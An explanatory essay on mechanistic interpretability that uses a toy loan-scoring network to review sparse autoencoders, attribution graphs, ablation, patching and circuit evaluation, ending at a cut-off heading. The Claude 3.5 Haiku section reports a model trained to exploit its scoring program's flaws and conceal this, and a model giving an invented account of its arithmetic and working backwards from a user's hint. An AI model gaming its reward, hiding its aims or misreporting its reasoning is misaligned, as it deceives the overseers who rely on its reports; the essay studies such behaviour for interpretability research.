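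The units might also have been responding only to certain curved objects in the training pictures, so the team showed them artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The units still responded. Finally, the team set the weights of an empty network by hand, following their description, and its curve detectors behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence for the description, because a wrong one would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. But it covers one ability in the early layers of an image classifier, which is much less than the holistic account that Kästner and Crook want.

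Creel doubted that a map of a deep network's parts would help anyone, because the parts are tiny and numerous. Rabiza replies that she was thinking of single units, and that a map of larger parts, such as circuits, is better. He accepts that such a map may still not reveal the overall rule the network follows, and that most people would need technical training to use it.

Rabiza also considers whether a network is a mechanism. Philosophers usually apply the word to physical things like hearts, whereas a network is a list of numbers that many different computers can run. He answers that the network's parts have functions and an organisation, so researchers can analyse it at that level without describing the hardware. This seems enough for the purpose, since few people who ask why a bank refused a loan want to know about its processors.

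### Four conditions and a gamble

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic.

The explanation must be *model-level*, meaning that it explains the network itself and not the larger system around it. For the toy network, it would leave out the pass mark of 8 and the clerk who typed the wrong address history. It must also be *ontic*, meaning that the things it mentions really exist in the network, as h2 does. A formula that only predicts the output, like the one LIME fits, fails this condition. The explanation must be *causal-mechanistic*, following the causes step by step from input to output without gaps. And it must be *falsifiable*, so that an experiment could show it to be wrong.

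Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these conditions to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. A description of the rival bank's network would be behaviourally faithful to the toy bank's network, but not explanatorily faithful, because it includes two units that the toy bank's network doesn't have.

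This distinction assumes that there is something inside the network for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is, because a network that does well on new cases must have picked up some of the regularities in its training data, and its internal computations contain an implicit explanation of its results. (They allow that a network may sometimes just memorise answers or rely on a bag of rough tricks.)

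Mechanistic interpretability researchers also assume that people can understand the mechanisms they find. A network might use "alien concepts", which affect its behaviour but which nobody could understand even with a good explanation and plenty of time. If many important concepts were like this, mechanistic interpretability would largely fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the hope that they aren't. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and invite others to prove or refute them.

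Kästner and Crook are hopeful because scientists have often invented new concepts for unfamiliar things. That is a reason to try, but we can't judge from the successes so far how much of a network people can understand, because researchers publish the parts they managed to name. A better method may make sense of the other parts, or they may be too alien for people to understand.

### Switching off the "recently moved" unit

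A researcher who has named a part of a network still has to show that it affects the decision. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the available methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene in it. A researcher could learn by observing that h2 is active whenever an applicant has moved recently, but that alone doesn't show that the network uses this information.

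In *ablation*, the researcher removes a part's contribution, often by setting its activity to zero, and reruns the model. In *patching*, she replaces its activity with a value recorded from another case. Either test can be done on the toy applicant by hand:

| Intervention | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 | 4 | Refusal |
| Set h2 to zero | 12 | 0 | 12 | Approval |
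| Copy h2 from someone with four years at the address | 12 | 1 | 8 | Approval |
| Set h2 to an average customer's value, say 1.5 | 12 | 1.5 | 6 | Refusal |
| Set h1 to zero | 0 | 2 | −8 | Refusal |

Setting h2, the "recently moved" unit, to zero raises her score from 4 to 12 and turns the refusal into an approval. The refusal therefore depended on that unit's activity. The same claim would be false at the rival bank, whose model has no such unit.

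The fourth row shows that the result depends on the value the researcher substitutes for the original activity. h2 made the difference compared with someone who has no penalty, but not compared with an average customer. SHAP has the same problem with its choice of reference applicant, and looking inside the model doesn't remove it. A bank that reports an ablation should say which substitute value it used.

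Interventions can also help to show what a unit stands for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests: the unit's activity must carry information about the thing it stands for, the network must use that information, and the unit must be able to misrepresent that thing. If a researcher sets h2 to 2 for someone who has lived at his address for ten years, the network takes 8 points off his score as if he had just moved, so h2 passes all three tests.

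With this tiny model, the bank learns nothing from ablation that it couldn't learn by rerunning the file with five years at the address. Ablation is more useful when a feature depends on many inputs. Suppose a larger network never receives the address history but infers a recent move from a new phone number, a new employer and a change in where the applicant shops. Changing any one of these might barely affect the score, so a tester would have to guess which combination to change. A researcher who had found the internal feature for a recent move could switch it off directly.

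This is harder in real networks because nobody labels their features, they have far too many units for anyone to try every combination, and they often reach the same result by more than one route. If the toy network had another unit that took a further 8 points off the applicant for a new phone number, she would score −4, and removing either penalty alone would still leave her refused, at 4. A researcher who tested the two units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had mattered. The researcher would also first need to find units that each stand for one thing, and large networks seldom have them.

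### Units that mean several things

In a large network, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts.

In an invented example, two units in a larger credit network represent three features. "Recently moved" activates only the first unit, "irregular income" activates only the second, and "student" activates both, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. A researcher who studied only the first unit would find it active for both recent movers and students, so no single feature name would describe it.

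A feature in such a network is a direction, meaning a characteristic proportion of activity across units. Researchers often look for these directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. It converts the activity of a group of units into a much longer list of features, most of them at zero at any given moment, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from the list. In a common version, training minimises

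‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

Here *x* is the original activity, *x̂* is the rebuilt activity, and each *fᵢ* is the strength of one feature. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the features capture what was in the units. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so favours descriptions that use few features. With a low λ, the autoencoder may describe every case with a jumble of features that nobody can name, while a high λ makes it leave out things that the network represents.

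Suppose the two units have activities of 3 and 4. The autoencoder can rebuild these exactly as 5 times "student", since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4, or as 3 times "recently moved" plus 4 times "irregular income". The error is zero both ways, but the penalties are 5λ and 7λ, so the autoencoder uses "student". That is usually right if few people have both recently moved and have an irregular income. For someone who fits both descriptions, the autoencoder would give the wrong feature.

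Rabiza describes an experiment in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units in a small language model. Some of the features were for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge who didn't know which were features and which were units found the features much easier to interpret. The team also had one language model write a short description of each feature or unit and another use the description to predict when it would be active. These predictions were more accurate for the features.

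Researchers choose the number of features. If they choose a larger number, a broad feature may split into several narrow ones, and there is no agreed way to tell which list is right. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think this is a problem only for people who expect every network to have one true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. Williams and colleagues would choose between descriptions by how well they support prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

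This is sensible, but it weakens the idea that looking inside a model reveals *the* real reason for a decision. Looking inside can still support a more modest claim. If switching off a feature reverses a refusal, that effect is a fact about the network, even if another researcher would have split the feature into three.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder also assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. If a network stores a concept another way, the autoencoder may miss it.

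### Drawing the path from input to output

Explaining a decision requires showing how features affect one another, not just listing them. Ameisen and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, do this with *attribution graphs*, diagrams that show which features were active in one case and how each influenced the next.

The toy network's graph is easy to draw. One part's influence on another is the first part's activity times the weight of the connection between them. The inputs to h1 are +30 from income, −8 from debt and a constant −10, which sum to 12. The inputs to h2 are a constant +5 and −3 from years at the address, which sum to 2. The score gets +12 from h1 and −8 from h2, for a total of 4. Anyone can trace the refusal back from the score to h2, and from there to the recorded three years at the address.

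A language model needs more preparation. It reads text in small pieces called tokens, roughly words or parts of words. Some of its layers process the information at each token, while others, called attention layers, move information between tokens. Ameisen and colleagues train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the processing layers with features that people can hope to name. Its training minimises

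Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · w · a).

The first sum compares each layer's real output, *y*, with the transcoder's version, *ŷ*. The second is again a sparsity penalty, in which *a* is a feature's activity, *w* is the size of its outgoing weights and *c* is a constant. The function tanh rises quickly and then levels off, so the penalty grows a lot when another feature becomes active but only a little when an active one gets stronger.

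Even with the largest transcoder the researchers trained for a small 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. For each text they study, they therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, which make the results match exactly but which nobody can interpret. They also keep the attention layers' behaviour fixed at what it was in the original run. They can then calculate every influence as they would in the toy network.

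The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short text, so researchers remove the parts that hardly affect the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. The smaller graph can still have tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand and name the groups. They then suppress a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. This check matters because the graph describes the substitute model, which might reach the same answer as the original in a different way.

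Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In one example, a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the label "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Similarly, a graph that traced a decision to refuse an applicant back to a feature for "bad risk" would be of no use to her, because it wouldn't show why the model classified her that way.

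The tools available in 2026 include sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs. Researchers can test the resulting hypotheses with ablation, patching and steering (turning features up or down). Outsiders can use many of these tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for building attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. With the open library *circuit-tracer*, users can generate a graph, explore it in a browser, and set features to chosen values to see how the output changes.

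### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The study's transcoder had 30 million features.

The researchers started with a sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer, Austin, or worked it out in two steps. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. To check this, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

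The addition case bears most directly on whether to believe a model's account of itself. Asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answered 95. It followed several paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. Another dealt only with the last digits and used a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

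That is how children learn to add at school, but the graph shows a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the two differ because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add as training adjusted its parameters, so its explanation need not match its method.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the addition graph by suppressing parts of it. Without the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as if it had kept the rough size but added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91. So the graph captures the main structure but leaves something out. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected contexts, such as when the model predicted the year of a journal article from the volume number and the year the journal began.

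In another case, the researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that a person had got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote out what looked like a normal calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, but the graph indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When it only had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it did work from the square root of 64, and a false hint didn't change its answer.

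The example closest to an important decision was medical. The researchers gave the model a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. When prompted to choose one more symptom to ask about, the model chose visual disturbances. The description didn't name a disease, but features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model. The pregnancy and the high blood pressure had contributed most to activating them. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model chose loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem that it had also represented.

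A doctor could use an explanation like this to check whether the model was considering a sensible diagnosis and on what evidence. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this example was a textbook case and that nobody should rely on the model's medical advice without an expert. In a harder example, the model sensibly suggested asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two most likely diagnoses or arrived at the question some other way.

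Several other cases concern behaviour that would be hard to guess:

- *Rhymes.* Before writing the second line of a couplet, the model already had features active for words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers activated a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended the line with it 70 percent of the time. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.
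- *Made-up facts.* Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model wrongly credited a well-known researcher with a paper he hadn't written, apparently because it recognised his name. With the features for familiar names suppressed strongly enough, it declined to answer.
- *A hidden aim.* Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to keep quiet about this. A feature for those flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text wasn't laid out as a conversation. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of one telltale habit, adding a verse about the poem it had just written, from about 48 to 12 percent.

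Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. So the study shows that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The estimate of a quarter is also based on the researchers' own impression of when they had learned something, and other people might count differently.

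A method that works for one refused customer in four would be a poor basis for requiring banks to explain every refusal, unless they could at least tell which refusals it worked for. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about safety, because they think there is a significant chance that their method would miss an important computation. Finding nothing wrong should therefore reassure people only a little.

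### Did anyone have to look inside?

Some of these findings could have come from ordinary experiments. In the cosine case, the researchers also varied the suggested answer, and the model's calculation always ended at whatever they had suggested. That alone shows that the suggestion determined the result. Wachter and colleagues' method of changing the inputs would have found this too.

Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools can often test a hypothesis once somebody has it, but they think coming up with the hypothesis is the difficult part and will get harder as models become more capable. A graph can suggest a hypothesis that nobody had in mind, whereas testing a model from outside finds only the influences that somebody thought to test. A trained person can often see the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and the general picture in an hour or two, although checking takes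 longer.

Williams and colleagues go further and reject the contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. Researchers need to observe behaviour to know what to explain, and ablation involves changing part of a model and watching what it does. Unusual mistakes can also reveal which algorithm a system uses, much as a teacher can tell from a child's wrong sums that the child forgets to carry.

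We can sometimes learn why a model made a decision without looking inside it. If the toy bank's applicant asks which fact led to her rejection, we can find out by changing facts in her file and rerunning it. Internal methods are more useful when nobody suspected the influence, or when it depends on a combination of inputs that nobody would think to change together. They are also the only way to settle questions about the model's steps, such as whether it carried the 1 when adding.

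## Whether internal explanations are true of the model

People who look inside models and people who doubt the value of doing so disagree first about whether the resulting explanations are true. Researchers can name a feature, draw a circuit and tell a convincing story about a refusal, and the story may still be wrong. Four tests apply to such a story, and the toy bank's network can illustrate them:

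- *Faithfulness.* Does the model really take the steps that the explanation describes? An account of the toy network in terms of the rival bank's units would fail this test.
- *Completeness.* How much of the model's behaviour does the explanation cover? An account that mentioned only h1 would be right about everyone with five years at their address, and wrong about some people who have moved.
- *Uniqueness.* Does an incompatible explanation fit the evidence equally well?
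- *Prediction.* Does the explanation correctly say what the model will do in cases that nobody used to work it out?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls faithfulness "the non-negotiable scientific requirement". But as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out, researchers have no accepted way to measure faithfulness or completeness.

### Do the named features belong to the model?

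Many internal explanations get their features from sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing these features on a practical task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few features should also work on unfamiliar prompts. They compared such detectors with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activity with weights fitted to labelled examples. The final test included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) that hadn't appeared in training.

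The linear probe scored 0.999 on the final test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new kinds of prompt. A linear probe also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, which shows that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

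Partly because of these results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their doubts also applied to transcoders, which Anthropic's attribution graphs depend on. They kept autoencoders as a tool because one feature had exposed a flaw in their data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could succeed by detecting question marks.

A poor detector doesn't prove that the features are false of the model. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. But other comparisons have also found little advantage in using autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods were about as good at spotting flaws in data. Autoencoder features sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to the simple methods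 gave no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results kept disappearing once they had found a strong method to compare with.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the features more directly. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 features they had defined, so they knew what an autoencoder should find. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activity. Yet three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43 percent.

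They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These restricted versions did almost as well as normal ones on the standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's output. The other parts still learned from the model, so the features weren't meaningless. But an autoencoder can evidently score well without finding the model's own features.

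### Patches that work for the wrong reason

Ablation and patching show that a part of a model affects the output, but they can mislead people about how the model normally works.

Suppose the toy bank's network contains two more internal values, *p* and *q*. The value *p* always equals h2, so it is 2 for the refused applicant, but nothing in the network uses it. The value *q* would take 4 points off the score for each unit, but it is 0 for every real applicant. A researcher now copies values from a settled customer, for whom both are 0:

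| What the researcher copies | *p* | *q* | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the sum, *p* + *q* | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| Only the difference, *p* − *q* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both values | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the second row, the sum has to become 0 while the difference stays at 2, which forces *q* down to −1. The score rises to 8 and the bank approves the loan. The penalty actually comes from h2, and the patch changes the score by activating a connection that no real application uses. The researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that they had found where the network stores the fact that the applicant moved recently and how it uses that fact. Makelov and colleagues described this error for language models in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Other researchers have disputed how often it occurs.

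In the last row, copying both values changes nothing, which suggests checking a part's effect against the effect of the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a researcher splits an internal state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. Here the effects are +4 and −4, which add up to 0. So a part can have a bigger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

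This happens often with methods that learn which part to copy. In one small model reading a film review, changing a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the goal of the search, from finding the largest possible effect to matching the effect of the full replacement. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared. The excess had therefore come mostly from the search method and was little evidence of how the network works.

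In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted unused pathways in four language models to measure how often patches succeed through them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of the learned patches' successes depended mainly on these pathways when the pathways were visible in the activity of single units.

The results for unaltered models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches showed signs of the problem. In a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen's search excluded the directions most likely to hold the real mechanism. Their check can miss a pathway that keeps every unit within its normal range.

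Removing units can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 units in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while removing 12 random units had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 units' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The units' activity was nearly the same whatever the question, so there was no sign that they held information about any particular city. Comparing them only with random units might have led a researcher to mistake them for a circuit specific to Paris.

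These findings are relevant to Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku because some of its experiments multiplied the strength of features by up to 15. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) cites this as a case where the intervention may have pushed the model far outside its natural range. Still, the experiment that swapped Texas for California is hard to dismiss on these grounds, because a damaged network would be unlikely to produce the right capital.

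### What a circuit leaves out

A circuit can include real steps and still cover only the easy cases. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by checking whether circuits make the same mistakes as the models they describe.

Zhang and colleagues' main example was a much-studied task for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already found several circuits for this task. Zhang and colleagues kept each circuit, replaced everything else in the model with average values, and compared the circuit's answers with the full model's. The answers matched on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the sentences the full model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong.

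There were only two names to choose from, so a program that always gave the correct name would agree with GPT-2 on 100 percent of the sentences GPT-2 got right and 0 percent of those it got wrong. The circuits behaved more like that program than like GPT-2. Ordinary testing hides this because GPT-2 rarely makes mistakes. It made 225 in one set of 26,000 sentences, so a circuit could reproduce none of them and still agree with GPT-2 99 percent of the time.

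The gap was smaller for some other tasks, and one circuit for completing descriptions of computer code reproduced mistakes slightly better than correct answers. Even for GPT-2's sentences, Zhang and colleagues recovered much of what was missing by restoring attention heads (the units that move information between words) at 63 combinations of head and position. The share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Most of the mistakes came from the omitted parts, so those parts were not noise.

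### Several accounts of one network

Even a perfect match between a circuit and a model may not show how the model works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to output yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network could do this by checking that at least one input is on but not both, or by checking for the first without the second and for the second without the first.

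Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough to search exhaustively and found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time on its own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logical steps. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for where the network carries it out. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every intervention test perfectly. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so requiring a match to pass intervention tests, rather than merely agree with the network, still didn't settle which algorithm the network carries out.

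The typical number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the network's hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they perform many tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation helps, but it can still leave more than one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other.

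In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for the task of copying a sequence, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits contained different connections. But in all except the smallest model, a core that most of them shared gave at least 99 percent of their performance, and circuits found with rare words also worked for common ones. So two different circuits may each describe part of the same mechanism.

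Yavuz's study suggests something similar about redundancy. One riddle leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from him to the villain, Scar. Yavuz could make a model answer "Simba" to the riddle by copying in the activity of 12 units from a simpler question whose answer is Simba. This sort of patch changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 tests across various riddles and three models. In 17 of those 28, two groups of units with no member in common could each change the answer alone. An account that named one group as *the* cause would be wrong, but it could be right if it named both.

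The results in Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) are less encouraging. He asked what would happen if several competent analysts used circuits to write the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. He ran 15,840 analyses of GPT-2 small on the task with the two names, varying only choices that published tools already offer. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable claim about where in the model the computation happens and how widely it is spread. Two of these usable analyses, picked at random, make different claims 73.2 percent of the time. The most common claim placed the computation in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

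Some of this disagreement comes from circuits that no careful analyst would submit as an explanation. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small gave the right answer about half the time, no better than chance. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and by location alone, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed. The circuits agreed more often than random ones did, so the analyses had found something, but an auditor would want more than better-than-random agreement.

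How much this matters depends on what the rival explanations disagree about. The toy bank's applicant needn't care which unit lowered her score, but she will care a great deal if they disagree about whether the network penalises moving or penalises immigrants. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a similar case in machine translation, where a system might choose a person's gender from their profession or use gender directly. Researchers could reproduce the evidence for both readings, and would need new cases where the two imply different translations to decide between them.

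### Predicting new cases

Some internal evidence predicts what models will do with unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets always gave the same answer as checking that the brackets nest properly. The two rules give different answers for a string like "))((", which has equal numbers but doesn't nest.

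All the models learned the training task almost perfectly, so their answers on it didn't show which rule they would apply to such strings, but their attention patterns did. Models with units that tracked violations of nesting, even on ordinary strings, usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones.

Li and colleagues then disabled these patterns. Disabling one type made the models worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but disabling another type made them better at it. The second type was a reliable sign that a model followed the rule, even though it interfered with following it. An explanation can therefore predict a model's behavior without being faithful to how the model produces it.

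The experiment also exposed a weakness in ordinary ablation. Disabling the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues also mention a success with a causal explanation. Other researchers had studied how a language model keeps count, and they used its attention patterns to work out an input that should fool it. The input did fool the model, which is good evidence for their explanation, because they would have had little reason to try that input otherwise.

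### Is a short account bound to miss what matters?

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think such successes will remain rare. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, they argue that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model wouldn't have needed to be so big. A short account must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the cases in which models do harm.

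Skeptics also think that attempts to explain models by looking inside them have a poor record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly.

As this argument would lead us to expect, Zhang and colleagues' circuits reproduced the routine answers but not the mistakes. But the same study shows that researchers can recover lost detail when they look for it. Doing so made the explanation longer and still left out a quarter of the mistakes.

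The argument about size is also much stronger against explaining a whole model, which is what Kästner and Crook want, than against explaining one decision. Most of the information in those terabytes, such as French grammar and football results, is irrelevant to why a model refused a particular loan.

Smith and colleagues also defend modest answers, despite their own disappointing results. They doubt that researchers will find a complete set of true concepts inside a model, or that one exists. But they think a decent approximation might be enough to track down a strange failure or find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more ambitious. According to AI Frontiers, he called for more work on mechanistic interpretability in an April 2025 essay and looked forward to an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks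 and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active and can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. That is true, but doctors still find scans useful, so the comparison is a better argument for partial explanations than for giving up.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour looking inside models, by studying patterns spread over many units and using them to detect or change traits such as honesty. DeepMind's linear probe fits this approach well, since it was simple and nearly perfect. But a probe can show that a model has registered a harmful request without showing how it did so or what it did next.

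*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that incomplete explanations and the other known problems are "not fundamental barriers". This is more a judgement than a proven result, and the review acknowledges that even a correct explanation may not let anyone control the model reliably. For now, partial explanations are good enough only for people who know which cases they cover. This is a serious limit for anyone who suspects a mistake, because the tested circuits covered mistakes worst.

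### Auditing the claims

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a system for checking this kind of research. It starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that each was partly right, and that their methods differed too much for the two to be compared. Someone deciding whether to use a model in a hospital couldn't have known which explanation to believe.

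Their proposal has three parts. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a shared platform, which others could add to at any time after publication. The field would use these discussions to develop guidelines, such as testing a method on a randomised model and reporting the examples for which an explanation fails. Finally, a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that people could see which claims are undermined if an experiment or assumption turns out to be wrong.

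Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct, or relying on the system before it has matured. But the sample guidelines would already have helped. The comparison with partly random autoencoders is a check of this sort, as is testing a circuit on the model's mistakes.

The proposal has no rule for what to conclude when several careful analyses disagree. Mahale suggests that whoever files an explanation should list all the defensible ways of doing the analysis and report what share of them supports the claim. A regulator could then require, say, 80 percent. In his own experiment, 41 percent of the analyses supported the most common claim. The rule measures only agreement, so an error shared by the analyses would pass, but the rule would stop a company from reporting only the analysis that suits it.

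### Are internal explanations rationalisations?

Critics call LIME's explanations rationalisations, and the same charge can apply to researchers who look inside models. These researchers name the features, decide which of many possible circuits to publish, and may stop looking when an explanation makes sense to them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that some explanations may be only "artifacts of human-imposed narratives".

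Internal explanations are in one way more open to the charge that they aren't true of the model. A circuit is supposed to describe the model's steps, so it can be wrong about them, while LIME can't because it doesn't describe them. People may also trust a circuit more readily because it comes from inside the model.

But an internal explanation need not be a rationalisation, which is a story its author would have told whatever the real cause was. An experiment can refute an internal explanation, as Yavuz's comparison would have refuted the "Paris circuit". An explanation can also leave things out without being a rationalisation, as Fleisher's example of the gas law shows, provided that people know its limits.

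The charge is fair when people claim more than they have tested. Suppose a bank switches off a unit in a large network and an applicant's refusal becomes an approval. The bank has learned that this change reverses this decision, but not yet that the unit represents the applicant's recent move, that the network normally relies on the unit, or that the same explanation holds for the next applicant. If it tells the applicant all three on the basis of one experiment, it is rationalising, even though the experiment was sound.

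## Which demands internal explanations can meet

A bank could have a true and complete account of its network's internal steps and still not know what to write to an applicant it refused. So people who agree that an internal explanation is true can disagree about whom it helps.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, think their own field has neglected this problem. They would judge interpretability research by whether it changes a decision someone makes outside the field. They also ask how precisely the researchers describe that decision and whether anyone has tested it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who said they weren't actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues add that different people need different explanations. An engineer wants to know what caused an error, a clinician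 wants an explanation in medical terms, and an auditor wants a summary of the whole system.

### The applicant

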